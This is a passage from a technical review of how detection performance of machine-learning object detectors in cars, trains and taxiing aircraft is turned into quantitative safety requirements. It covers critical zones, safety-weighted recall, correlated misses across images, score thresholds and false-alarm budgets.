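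This crash rate would be unacceptable, but it is an upper limit, and it is high mainly because there is so little data. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of it, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars there than elsewhere. It missed three cars in 67 crowded frames, a rate of 4.5%, but with so few frames the upper confidence limit is 11%. The linking expression magnifies the difference between these two rates. At 4.5%, the probability of at least 14 misses would be about $10^{-7}$, nearly 20,000 times lower than at 11%.

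The assumption of independence has the opposite effect. Salay and colleagues concede that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too. If this happens with one stopped car in 1,000, the probability of the pattern is at least $10^{-3}$, ten times the supposed upper limit. The example is therefore more convincing as a way to identify the hazardous error, 14 missed frames during one approach, than as an estimate of the crash rate.

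### Critical zones

Drawing a zone around the vehicle and requiring detection only there takes much less analysis. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) uses a rectangle in front of the car. The detector must not miss any vehicle inside the rectangle. A miss outside it poses no immediate danger, though developers still try to keep errors there few.

The right size for the zone depends on the vehicle's speed and brakes. The car in the ISCaP example needs about 35 metres to stop comfortably from 40 km/h and leave a gap of 4 metres. From 80 km/h it would need 127 metres, so a fixed zone is either too short at high speed or needlessly long at low speed. Trains can't steer, so their zone has a simpler shape. It covers the track and its clearance, as far ahead as the stopping distance.

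Other researchers calculate the zone from how road users could move. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes two such methods. Topan and colleagues consider the worst-case positions that road users can reach within a set time. Lyssenko and colleagues assume that the automated car stays in its lanes, and use a map to find where it can go. Worst-case zones are less likely to leave out a dangerous object, but in dense city traffic they may include nearly everything, in which case recall inside the zone is almost the same as plain recall.

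If a detector misses a pedestrian one step outside a zone, the miss doesn't count, even if she is about to step in. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) reduces this problem by measuring recall separately for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision and for those that could collide with the car. These figures are still shares of real objects, so engineers can use them to estimate a miss probability. A requirement of "no misses in the zone" is harder to use because Cheng wants developers to demonstrate it on the training set, and a detector with no misses there can still miss objects on the road.

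Cheng treats only misses as a safety problem and considers false alarms a performance problem. He reverses this for driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking, because the driver remains in control and can compensate for a miss, while unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision.

### Safety-weighted recall and reliability-weighted precision

Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object a weight between 0 and 1 instead of placing it inside or outside a zone. They assume that the vehicle and the object both keep their present velocity. From this they calculate the current distance $d$, the closest distance $r$ that the two will reach, and the time $t$ until then. Each of the three yields a score that falls from 1 to 0 as the value rises to a chosen maximum:

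$$\kappa_d = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{D_{\max}^2}\right)$$

The scores $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_t$ have the same form, with maximum values $R_{\max}$ and $T_{\max}$. The weight combines them:

$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

One high score is enough for a high weight. In one of their scenes, with maximum values of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, an overlooked car right beside the vehicle has a weight of 0.98. Another within 30 metres but heading elsewhere has 0.60, and distant cars not on a collision course have 0.

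Safety-weighted recall $R_S$ and reliability-weighted precision $P_R$ are sums of these weights:

$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{TP} \kappa'}{\sum_{TP} \kappa + \sum_{FN} \kappa} \qquad\qquad P_R = \frac{\sum_{TP} \kappa}{\sum_{TP} \kappa' + \sum_{FP} \kappa'}$$

Here $\kappa$ comes from an object's labelled position and velocity, and $\kappa'$ from the detector's estimates. Both measures are capped at 1. A false detection just in front of the vehicle lowers $P_R$ more than a distant one because it is more likely to interrupt the drive.

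Ccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors, seven using lidar and two using cameras, on 150 scenes of 20 seconds each from the driving dataset nuScenes. They considered only cars. For 1,500 combinations of the three maximum values, they ranked the detectors by weighted average precision and compared the result with the ranking by ordinary average precision. The rankings differed for 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the labelled centre, and for 1,425 when the limit was 4 metres.

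However, the changes involve small differences. At 0.5 metres, the detector with the highest ordinary average precision scored 0.722 and the runner-up 0.717. With weights, the runner-up led by 0.7903 to 0.7895, under one of the combinations that changed the ranking most. The two camera-based detectors were far behind at 0.5 metres with or without weights. In this test, the weights mattered mainly for choosing between detectors of similar quality.

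The formulas also have some odd consequences. If a car ahead drives at the same speed as the vehicle, the two never get closer, so $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_t$ are set to zero. At 25 metres, with $D_{\max}$ at 30, the formulas give the car a weight of only 0.31, although the vehicle might accelerate into the car if it no longer detects it. Yet cars that will pass safely in the next lane get a $\kappa_r$ close to 1.

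Safety-weighted recall can equal 1 even when the detector has missed an object. Suppose the detector finds a car with a true weight of 0.5 but places it too close, so that $\kappa'$ is 0.9, and misses another car with a weight of 0.4. Then $R_S = 0.9/(0.5+0.4) = 1$.

### How far safety metrics agree

Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared these weighted measures with a metric that doesn't need weights set by hand. Planning KL divergence (PKL), which Philion and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how much detection errors change the vehicle's plans. A planning program predicts a probability distribution over the vehicle's future positions twice, once from the detector's output and once from the labels. PKL is the KL divergence between the two distributions, so 0 means identical plans.

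They ran one detector on 894 moments from nuScenes and combined $R_S$ and $P_R$ into a single score, their harmonic mean. On this ordinary traffic, the score's correlation with PKL was weak, at 0.21 (or 0.32 for ranks). The correlation rose to a moderate level, about 0.6, when they created obvious misses by deleting some correct detections near the vehicle and kept only simple scenes with at most four cars.

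In one scene, the metrics ranked two detectors in opposite order. The first detector reported two non-existent cars just in front of the vehicle, and its weighted score was only 0.69, against 0.96 for the second. Yet the first detector's PKL was better, at 0.68 against 3.67. When the researchers deleted the second detector's detection of the nearest car, that detector's PKL improved slightly, to 3.31. Evidently, a planner can arrive at a better path by accident when it has less information about the road.

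Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that both metrics indicate safety and that developers should use them together, noting that only the weighted measures separate misses from false alarms. But they compared the metrics with each other and with injected errors, not with collisions, so even close agreement wouldn't have shown that either metric predicts accidents. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that PKL yields no physical quantity that engineers could interpret for an individual error. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) comes closer to the evidence a safety case needs, because it checks its metric, USC, against the collision rate in a simulation where the vehicle acts on its detections.

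### Boxes that are too small and detections that come too late

A detection can count as correct in an evaluation and still lead to a collision. Some collision-avoidance programs keep a fixed distance, or buffer, from each predicted box. Cheng explains that the danger arises when the real object extends beyond its box by more than this buffer. With a buffer of half a metre, a box that cuts off 30 centimetres of a cyclist is harmless, but one that cuts off 70 centimetres should count as a miss in the hazard calculation, whatever its IoU. USC is stricter and requires the box to cover the whole object, both from the vehicle's viewpoint and from above.

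Developers can also make the boxes bigger. Cheng and colleagues measure how much each predicted box in the training images would have to grow to cover the labelled pedestrian. They then enlarge every box in operation by the largest ratios found, which are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height in their illustration. When a detector outputs several overlapping boxes for one object, the software normally keeps only the one with the highest score. In his earlier paper, Cheng draws a new box around all of them instead.

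Both remedies take up road space. The ratios in the illustration make each box 2.3 times as large, so a pedestrian on the pavement may seem to block the road. Both remedies also depend on the labels. When Cheng and colleagues checked their argument with theorem-proving software, they found that it lacked the premise that the hand-drawn boxes in the training data cover the actual pedestrians. If annotators draw those boxes too tightly, the enlarged boxes may still be too small.

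Whether a late detection is hazardous depends on the vehicle's brakes. If the car in the ISCaP example first detects the stopped car at 35 metres or more, it can brake comfortably. Between 35 and 22 metres it has to brake harder. Below 22 metres it can't avoid the collision, so the detection counts as a missed encounter in the hazard calculation. If the first detection comes at 15 metres, for example, the car hits the stopped car at about 22 km/h, even without any reaction delay.

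Late detection still reduces the impact speed. This matters if the safety target distinguishes between degrees of harm, as the quantitative risk norm does. *EPSM* (2025) therefore combines an object's criticality with the likely severity of a collision if the detector misses it.

### From a weighted score to a probability

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 objects, and 100 of them are in the vehicle's path and within its stopping distance. Detector A is better at finding distant objects and detector B at finding close ones. In the weighted recall, objects in the path are weighted 0.9 and all others 0.1, and both detectors estimate these weights correctly.

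| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found in the path (of 100) | 90 | 99 |
| Objects found elsewhere (of 900) | 882 | 801 |
| Plain recall | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| Recall in the path | 90% | 99% |
| Safety-weighted recall | 94% | 94% |

A has clearly higher plain recall, but if the vehicle meets ten objects an hour in its path, and each object in the test set represents a whole encounter, A misses one an hour and B misses one every ten hours. Their safety-weighted recall is the same because the harmless, distant objects that A detects offset its dangerous misses.

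A safety-weighted recall of 94% can't be used in a fault tree, which needs a probability or a rate. Ceccarelli and Montecchi write that "we do not propose probabilities", and that their analysis isn't meant to prove the detectors safe. The score also depends on the chosen maximum values. A car 15 metres ahead, moving at the vehicle's own speed, has a weight of 0.44 if $D_{\max}$ is 20 metres and 0.75 if it is 30, although the danger is the same.

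Weights could enter a fault tree if they were probabilities themselves. Let $w_k$ be the probability that missing object $k$ for a whole encounter leads to an accident. Over $T$ hours of representative driving, the estimated accident rate is then

$$\text{accident rate} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k \text{ missed}} w_k$$

If $w_k$ is the same for every object, the sum is again the product $\lambda q b$. Developers could estimate the weights by deleting detections in a simulator and counting the crashes, which is how Salay and colleagues propose to estimate the crash probability of a pattern. They would also have to keep the sum per hour, because dividing it by the total weight of all objects removes the number of encounters. Without these two steps, a weighted score can help developers compare detectors and find dangerous errors, but the number in the fault tree has to come from a miss rate for defined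 patterns or zones.

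## From a missed-encounter target to recall per image

Developers train and test a neural network on single images, so they need to convert the tolerable probability of a missed encounter into a recall per image. Pai's short calculation for the no-entry signs treats the network's errors in successive images as independent. If the errors are even weakly correlated, the calculated recall is far too low to meet the target.

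### The sign detector and its share of the target

A forward-facing camera on the aircraft sends video to a pre-processing program, which passes a sequence of images to the network. For each image, the network reports whether it has found a no-entry sign. A post-processing program collects these results and decides whether to confirm the sign. If it does, a controller alerts the pilots through the flight warning system. The controller can also brake the aircraft by itself, but Pai leaves that function out of his analysis.

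Pai takes his numbers from the fault tree in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which analyses a version of this system. The limit for a minor failure condition is $10^{-3}$ per flight hour, or $4 \times 10^{-3}$ over an average four-hour flight. The fault tree allocates a tenth of this, $4 \times 10^{-4}$, to signs that the detection function misses. With two signs per flight, the target is half that, $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

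Pai corrects the structure of the tree but keeps its budgets. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai classifies it as a malfunction, because the alert can fail to appear while all the equipment is working. In his version, a malfunction can originate in the flight warning system, the controller, the detection function or other hardware.

The budget for missed signs relies on Pai's assumptions that the camera works and is calibrated, that the images arrive undamaged and in the right order, and that nothing else in view looks like a no-entry sign. A dirty lens could also make the network miss a sign, so it would need its own entry in the fault tree.

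### Six detections in 12 images

The post-processing program confirms a sign if at least six of the 12 images in the 1.2-second detection window contain a detection, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images.

Let $p$ be the miss rate per image. If $p$ is the same for every image and the misses are independent, the number of misses $M$ follows a binomial distribution:

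$$P(M \ge 7) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which $i$ images contain the misses, and the other two factors give the probability of each such combination. (Pai prints the last exponent as $n-1$ instead of $n-i$ in two of his three equations. With that exponent, the result for a miss rate of 0.1 would be about half the correct value.)

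At a miss rate of 0.1, exactly seven misses have a probability of $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$ and exactly eight have $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. Nine or more misses add very little. The total is $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the tolerable probability. The total reaches the limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ at a miss rate of about 0.124, so a recall of 0.9 per image is enough, with some margin. If the system had to decide from a single image, it would need a recall of 0.9998.

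The required recall depends heavily on the confirmation rule. For the same target and the same 12 images, the binomial formula gives these limits:

| Detections required | Highest tolerable miss rate per image | Lowest sufficient recall per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 3 of 12 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 5 of 12 | 0.173 | 82.7% |
| 6 of 12 | 0.124 | 87.6% |
| 7 of 12 | 0.083 | 91.7% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.026 | 97.4% |
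| 12 of 12 | 0.000017 | 99.998% |

Pai considers rules that require five, six or seven detections and chooses six. A rule that required only one would allow a network to miss almost half of all images, but a single false detection would trigger an alert. Pai's formula covers only cases where a sign is present, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alerts a lenient rule would cause.

If the budget were split equally between missed signs and false alerts, the limit on the miss rate would fall from 0.124 to about 0.111, and a rate of 0.1 would still be acceptable.

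A much shorter detection window would eliminate the margin. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, an earlier study of a runway sign detector by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, required recognition only within 75 metres, whereas Pai's system starts at 85. At Pai's taxiing speed, braking rate and pilot reaction time, starting at 75 metres would reduce the window from 12 images to five. With a rule of three detections in five images, the network would need a recall of 97.2%.

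The earlier study requires a precision above 95%, a threshold chosen arbitrarily rather than through such a derivation. For the network, it defines precision as the number of correct detections divided by the number of labelled signs, which is actually recall.

### Pai's ten requirements

Pai writes the results down as ten requirements, most of them in pairs that express the same condition in terms of misses and in terms of detections:

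| Requirements | What they apply to | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The whole detection function, per sign | Misses fewer than $2 \times 10^{-4}$, confirms at least 0.9998 |
| 3 and 4 | The post-processing program | Confirms at six or more detections, rejects at seven or more misses |
| 5 and 6 | The network, per image | Miss rate at most 0.1, recall at least 0.9 |
| 7 | The network, per series of 12 images | Share of misses at most 0.187 |
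| 8 | The network, over all inputs in service | Miss rate at most 0.124 |
| 9 and 10 | The network, on the test set | Miss rate at most 0.1, recall at least 0.9 |

Requirement 8 refers to the network's true miss rate in service, which nobody can measure exactly, while Requirements 9 and 10 refer to an estimate of it from a test set. The difference between 0.124 and 0.1 allows for error in the estimate, and Pai uses that difference to calculate how many test images he needs.

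Requirement 7 is harder to interpret. Pai takes the average number of misses in 12 images at a miss rate of 0.1, adds one standard deviation and divides by 12:

$$\frac{1.2 + 1.04}{12} = 0.187$$

This requirement allows two misses in a series of 12 but not three. Yet the post-processing program confirms a sign even with six misses, and a network with independent misses and a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would have three or more misses in 11% of series. If the requirement applied to every series, a network that meets all the other requirements would fail it. It makes more sense as a warning level that prompts developers to look at any series with three or more misses.

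### The original calculation

Dmitriev and colleagues chose a more lenient rule of five detections and derived a tolerable miss rate of 0.19 per image. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with little justification, although they acknowledged that a binomial distribution is more precise.

A Poisson distribution describes how often rare events happen when there is no fixed upper limit on their number. It approximates the binomial distribution well when $p$ is very small. A miss rate of 0.1 or 0.19 isn't small enough, and the Poisson distribution gives some probability to 13 misses in 12 images. It overstates the risk in this range. For Pai's design, with six detections and a miss rate of 0.1, it gives $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ instead of the binomial's $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$, so the design would narrowly fail.

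Pai doesn't say which target the miss rate of 0.19 was meant to meet. With five detections required, the system misses a sign if the network misses it in at least eight images. At a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial formula gives this a probability of $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$, which matches the budget per flight before Pai halves it to account for two signs. So 0.19 was most likely meant to meet the unhalved budget. It doesn't seem to come from a plain Poisson count of misses, which would give $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$ for the same inputs, six times the budget.

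If this is right, a miss rate of 0.19 is too high to meet a per-sign target. With five detections and a target of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, the limit is 0.173. The difference between the two studies' miss rates, 0.19 and 0.1, therefore comes from the confirmation rule, the target and Pai's safety margin. The choice of distribution seems to matter less than any of these.

### Why successive images fail together

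Both studies assume that each image gives an independent chance of detecting the sign. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) makes the same assumption in the fault tree of another emergency braking system, as do Salay and colleagues in their example of a car approaching a stopped car.

Successive images of the same sign are almost the same. An aircraft taxiing at 15.4 metres per second moves about 1.5 metres between images. Over the series of 12, its distance from the sign falls from 85 to 68 metres, which makes the sign look only a quarter larger. The paint, lighting, weather and background hardly change in 1.2 seconds. If the network misses a faded sign in low sun in one image, it will probably miss it in the next too.

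The same is true for landing aircraft. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) examines a network that finds runways, and describes each simulated image by the approach angle and the distance to the runway. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second moves 7 metres between images at ten images a second, while the distances in the study range over more than 7 kilometres. Successive images therefore have similar angles and distances, and a network that fails on one is likely to fail on the next.

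The outputs of Pai's network for successive images aren't necessarily independent, even though the network has no memory and one output has no influence on the next. Similarly, two students who sit an exam in separate rooms don't influence each other, but both are likely to get a hard question wrong.

### What correlation does to the result

In the binomial model, every sign is equally hard to detect. A beta-binomial model drops this assumption. Each sign has its own miss rate $X$, which varies between signs according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. For a given sign, misses in different images are still independent. If $\mu$ is the average miss rate over all signs, then the correlation between misses in any two images of the same sign is

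$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With $\rho = 0$, all signs are equally hard and the model is the same as the binomial one. With $\rho = 1$, the network misses some signs in every image and never misses the others. The probability of exactly $i$ misses in 12 images is

$$P(M = i) = \binom{12}{i} \frac{B(i+a,\; 12-i+b)}{B(a,b)}, \qquad a = \mu\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}, \quad b = (1-\mu)\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

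where $B$ is the beta function. The table keeps Pai's rule of six detections. The second column gives the probability of missing a sign at an average miss rate of 0.1, and the third gives the recall that would meet the target of $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

| Correlation between images | Probability of missing a sign at a recall of 90% | Recall per image needed for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 87.6% |
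| 0.011 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 90% |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |
| 0.3 | 4.4 × 10⁻² | 99.94% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.98% |

A correlation of about 0.011 uses up Pai's entire margin. At 0.1, which is still weak, the system misses one sign in 120, about 40 times the tolerable rate. With two signs per flight, it would miss one roughly every 60 flights. At 0.3, it misses one sign in 23, and the required recall per image is close to what it would be if the system had only one image of each sign.

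A faster camera wouldn't solve this. At a correlation of 0.1, about 0.3% of signs have a miss rate above one half, and taking more images of these signs only makes the system more certain to miss them. Even with unlimited images, the probability of missing a sign would therefore stay at about 0.3%, roughly 15 times the target. If the misses were independent, requiring 12 detections in 24 images would reduce it to less than one in ten million. More images help only if they differ in what makes the sign hard to detect, for example because they show it from another angle.

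The beta-binomial model is not the worst case either. Suppose the network never recognises three signs in 20,000, perhaps because they are partly hidden, and misses the others independently at a rate of 0.1. The three signs contribute $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ and the others $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which add up to the whole target, yet the correlation is only about 0.0014. Two networks with the same recall and correlation can therefore have quite different probabilities of missing a sign, depending on whether many signs are slightly harder than average or a few are impossible.

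There is a limit that holds for any kind of dependence. At a miss rate of $p$, the network has an average of $12p$ misses per sign. Every sign that the system misses accounts for at least seven of them, so

$$P(M \ge 7) \le \frac{12\,p}{7}$$

For $p = 0.1$, this only guarantees that the system misses no more than 17% of signs. To guarantee the target this way, the network would need a recall of 99.988%, which is even higher than a system that decides on a single image would need. The whole benefit of the confirmation rule thus depends on what developers can show about the dependence between images.

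### Pai's defence

Pai knows that the images are correlated and uses the binomial model only to set the ten requirements, which meet the target by construction. Developers must then test the system against all ten with realistic, correlated data.

He also compares the best network, which always detects the sign, with the worst, which always misses it. Random behaviour lies between these extremes, so he considers requirements based on it a tolerable worst case. He concludes that any network that verifiably meets these requirements will also meet the safety target.

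If the tests include Requirement 1, the conclusion holds trivially, because Requirement 1 is the target. It does not hold if the tests cover only the requirements on single images. Suppose a network misses one sign in ten in every image where that sign appears, and always detects the other nine. Its recall is exactly 0.9 and it meets Requirements 5, 6, 9 and 10, yet the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the tolerable number. At a recall of 0.9, random misses are close to the best case, and the result gets worse as misses cluster on particular signs.

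A recall of 0.9 isn't strictly necessary either. If a network always misses the sign in the first six images, when it is small, and always finds it in the last six, its recall is only 50%, but the system still confirms every sign. Pai argues that the miss rate is constant because the images come from the same source and are therefore identically distributed. But the sign looks larger as the aircraft approaches, so the miss rate probably falls somewhat during the series.

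The defence does justify using the calculation in design. Developers can use it to find which confirmation rules are feasible, how much a longer window could help, and roughly how good a network has to be before a full test is worth the expense. For example, if a network has a recall of 80% and its misses are spread evenly over the images, they know that it won't pass with a rule of six detections. But a recall of 90% is no evidence that the system meets the target, and a safety case that cites it as evidence fails to account for the dependence between images.

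### A requirement per sign

To close the gap, developers need to set a requirement for the whole encounter, that the system must confirm at least 99.98% of signs, and test it directly. Pai's Requirements 1 and 2 already contain this condition, so a developer who adopts his list only has to include both in testing. They are the easiest to leave out, because ordinary evaluation programs report recall per image, not per encounter.

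A test of this requirement replays complete approaches through the whole chain, including the post-processing program, and counts each sign once. An ordinary image collection doesn't allow this. For their earlier sign detector, Dmitriev and colleagues generated images with a flight simulator at four airports, varying the distance, lateral offset and viewing angle. They randomly split 500 of these images into 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. Such a test set can show recall per image, but not whether misses cluster within an approach. A random split can also put two views of the same sign into the training and test sets, so the test can overstate how well the network detects new signs. Developers can avoid this by splitting the data by sign, or better still by airport.

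Recordings of whole approaches also let developers measure the correlation. In the beta-binomial model, the variance of the number of misses per sign is

$$\text{Var}(M) = 12\,\mu(1-\mu)\,(1 + 11\rho)$$

At an average miss rate of 0.1, the variance is 1.08 if the images are independent, 2.27 at a correlation of 0.1 and 4.64 at 0.3. A few hundred approaches should be enough to distinguish these values, and if the variance is well above 1.08, developers know early on that a recall of 90% won't be enough. They could then take a stricter recall from the table as their new design goal, or look for what the difficult signs have in common. A low variance doesn't prove that 90% is enough, because if three signs in 20,000 are impossible to detect, a few hundred approaches would hardly ever include one.

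The requirement per image remains useful during development, when the network changes every few days and developers need quick results. Whether the system is acceptable depends on the requirement per sign. Testing that requirement takes much more data, because an approach with 12 images yields one result instead of 12, and the target allows only one missed sign in 5,000.

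## Choosing a threshold between misses and false alarms

A requirement to confirm 99.98% of signs doesn't limit how often a system reports a sign that isn't there. A developer could meet it by lowering the score threshold until the detector accepts almost every box, but the pilots would then get false alerts all the way to the runway. The threshold therefore also has to meet a limit on false alarms.

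### Reading the trade-off from a curve

A lower threshold accepts boxes with lower scores. Some of these boxes contain real objects in poor light, and others contain only shadows or bushes. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, point out that the scores of correct and false detections overlap considerably, so a threshold that removes false detections usually removes some correct ones too. If the detector outputs no box for a fallen tree, the system misses the tree at every threshold.

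To see the trade-off, developers replay recorded journeys at many thresholds. At each threshold, they measure the share of encounters the system misses and the number of false alarms it raises per hour, both at the output of the confirmation rule. They then plot misses against false alarms, preferably on logarithmic axes because both can vary by factors of thousands. Each threshold gives one point, and lowering the threshold moves the point down (fewer misses) and to the right (more false alarms).

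Suppose a driverless train meets one obstacle in 1,000 hours. With a tolerable hazard rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour and no other barrier, it may miss one obstacle in 10,000. Suppose also that it may brake needlessly at most once in 10,000 hours. An invented detector gives these results:

| Score threshold | Probability of a missed encounter | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
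| 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻² |

On the plot, the two limits bound a rectangle in the lower left corner, and a threshold is acceptable if its point lies inside. This detector's curve never enters the rectangle. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector just meets the limit on misses but raises ten times as many false alarms as allowed. At 0.6, it meets the limit on false alarms but misses six times as many obstacles as allowed.

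Developers can compare two detectors on the same plot. If the curves cross, one detector misses fewer objects under a strict false-alarm limit and the other misses fewer under a lenient one.

### Why precision cannot be a safety target

It is tempting to state the false-alarm limit as a precision, which evaluation programs report anyway. But precision depends on how often objects turn up. If a system meets $\lambda$ objects an hour, finds a share $R$ of them and raises $f$ false alarms an hour, its precision is

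$$P = \frac{\lambda R}{\lambda R + f}$$

Precision depends on how often encounters occur, even when the miss probability and false alarm rate stay the same. For example, a system with a recall of 0.99 per encounter and one false alarm per 1,000 hours has a precision of about 0.99 at two encounters a day. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, it raises about as many false alarms as correct ones, so its precision is about 0.50.

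Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the equivalent formula for a classifier, a program that answers yes or no for each input:

$$P = \frac{TPR}{TPR + FPR/r}$$

Here $TPR$ is recall, $FPR$ is the share of negative inputs that the classifier wrongly accepts, and $r$ is the ratio of positive to negative inputs. Williams measured the precision of a simple classifier on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then used the formula to predict its precision with only 500 positives. The prediction agreed well with the measured curve. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, also published in 2020, recommends plotting precision against the share of positives because precision changes with that share. Its example is a hypothetical classifier that finds 60% of positives and wrongly accepts 0.1% of negatives. The classifier's precision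 is 86% if one input in 100 is positive and 6% if one in 10,000 is.

A classifier with a low enough threshold accepts everything. Its recall is then 1, and its precision equals the share of positives in the data, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows. If a train takes ten images a second and sees one obstacle in 1,000 hours, and that obstacle appears in 12 images, the share is one in three million. Ceccarelli and Montecchi found a similar effect in a real detector, whose precision quickly dropped towards zero as they raised its recall.

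Precision doesn't measure misses. A detector that finds one pedestrian in ten and never raises a false alarm has a precision of 100%. If a detector does raise some false alarms, its precision rises when more trespassers start crossing the railway line, even though it misses more people per hour.

Developers can, however, derive a precision requirement from a false-alarm budget. If $F$ is the highest acceptable number of false alarms per hour, the system needs a precision of at least

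$$P_{\min} = \frac{\lambda R}{\lambda R + F}$$

With a recall of 0.99 per encounter, the formula gives:

| Encounters | Budget of 10⁻² per hour | Budget of 10⁻³ per hour | Budget of 10⁻⁴ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten an hour | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
| Two a day | 89% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| One in 1,000 hours | 9% | 50% | 91% |

The early study of the runway sign detector required a precision above 95%. If that requirement applied to confirmed signs, at two per flight, a precision of 95% would permit a false alert about every ten flights. Limiting false alerts to half of the detection function's budget of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight would require a precision of 99.99%.

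Any such requirement holds only for one encounter rate, and test recordings usually contain far more objects than ordinary operation. To convert a measured precision, developers first recover the false alarm rate with the encounter rate of the test:

$$f = \lambda_{\text{test}}\, R\, \frac{1-P}{P}$$

If the recordings show an obstacle every minute, a system with 99% recall and 99% precision raises 0.6 false alarms an hour. At the same false alarm rate, its precision would be only 12% on a line with two obstacles a day. Developers have to calculate $f$ anyway, so they might as well state the requirement per hour.

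### When a false alarm is a hazard

A false alarm is merely a nuisance if the system's reaction harms nobody and doesn't change how people respond to the next alarm. A train that sounds its horn at an empty track mostly annoys the neighbours. Unnecessary braking does more harm. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, notes that many trains can't release the emergency brake until they have stopped, and that such stops hold up other traffic and damage the vehicles. Gleirscher and colleagues still count stopping as the safe outcome for their freight train, but on a passenger train it may cause people to fall.

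Needless braking is itself a hazard on the road. The American road-safety agency NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of automatic emergency braking in Honda Insight and Passport cars in March 2024, and later a more detailed engineering analysis covering an estimated 295,125 vehicles. It had received 106 complaints of inadvertent braking, including reports of three crashes and eight injuries. These reports are not findings, and they can't be turned into a rate per hour because nobody knows how many drivers didn't complain. People are also more likely to report a crash than braking that did no harm. Still, the reports suggest that the probability $c$ that a false reaction causes harm is not negligible.

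Alerts to pilots cause harm less directly. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), false and nuisance alerts distract the crew, add to their workload and make errors more likely. The guidance also calls for a way to silence an alert triggered by a failure, but the control must not be so easy to reach that pilots use it by reflex. Pulling a circuit breaker is not acceptable as the primary method.

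Crews who get many false alerts may stop reacting to real ones. If the system misses a sign with probability $q$, and the pilots ignore a correct alert with probability $g$, then

$$\Pr(\text{no reaction}) = q + (1-q)\,g$$

With Pai's target of $q = 2 \times 10^{-4}$ and pilots who ignore one correct alert in 100, the total is about $10^{-2}$, or about 50 times the target. Improving the network's recall would make almost no difference. The analysis of misses in a warning system should therefore include false alerts, and developers need simulator trials with realistic numbers of false alerts to estimate $g$.

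### A railway metric for the horn and the brakes

Tagiew, of the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, proposes measuring a train's obstacle detection system by the distance at which it has detected a chosen percentage $X$ of obstacles and by its number of false alarms per hour. A system that detects an obstacle only on contact scores the same as one that never detects it.

A train can react only by sounding its horn or braking, and Tagiew gives each reaction its own false-alarm limit. The limit for emergency braking is $10^{-4}$ per hour, which he takes from KOMPAS, a German research project that reported in 2003. For the horn, he suggests $10^{-2}$ per hour "for orientation". At these limits, a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year could have up to 500 needless emergency stops and 50,000 needless horn signals a year. Both limits reflect what operators and residents might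 tolerate, not an accident calculation, so a safety case can't use them as hazard rates without further argument.

Even so, they are demanding. If every false detection triggered the brakes, a detector that processes ten images a second would be allowed only one per 360 million images.

The detection distance needed depends on the scenario. Tagiew considers a train that approaches a stranded car at 130 km/h and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If the train detects the car at 652 metres or more, it can stop in time. A later detection can still save the driver's life, because the horn can warn them to get out. With detection at 350 metres, about the greatest distance at which the driver can hear the horn, the train would hit the car at 88 km/h, but the driver would have 11.5 seconds to escape. Detection at 500 metres would give the driver about 14 seconds.

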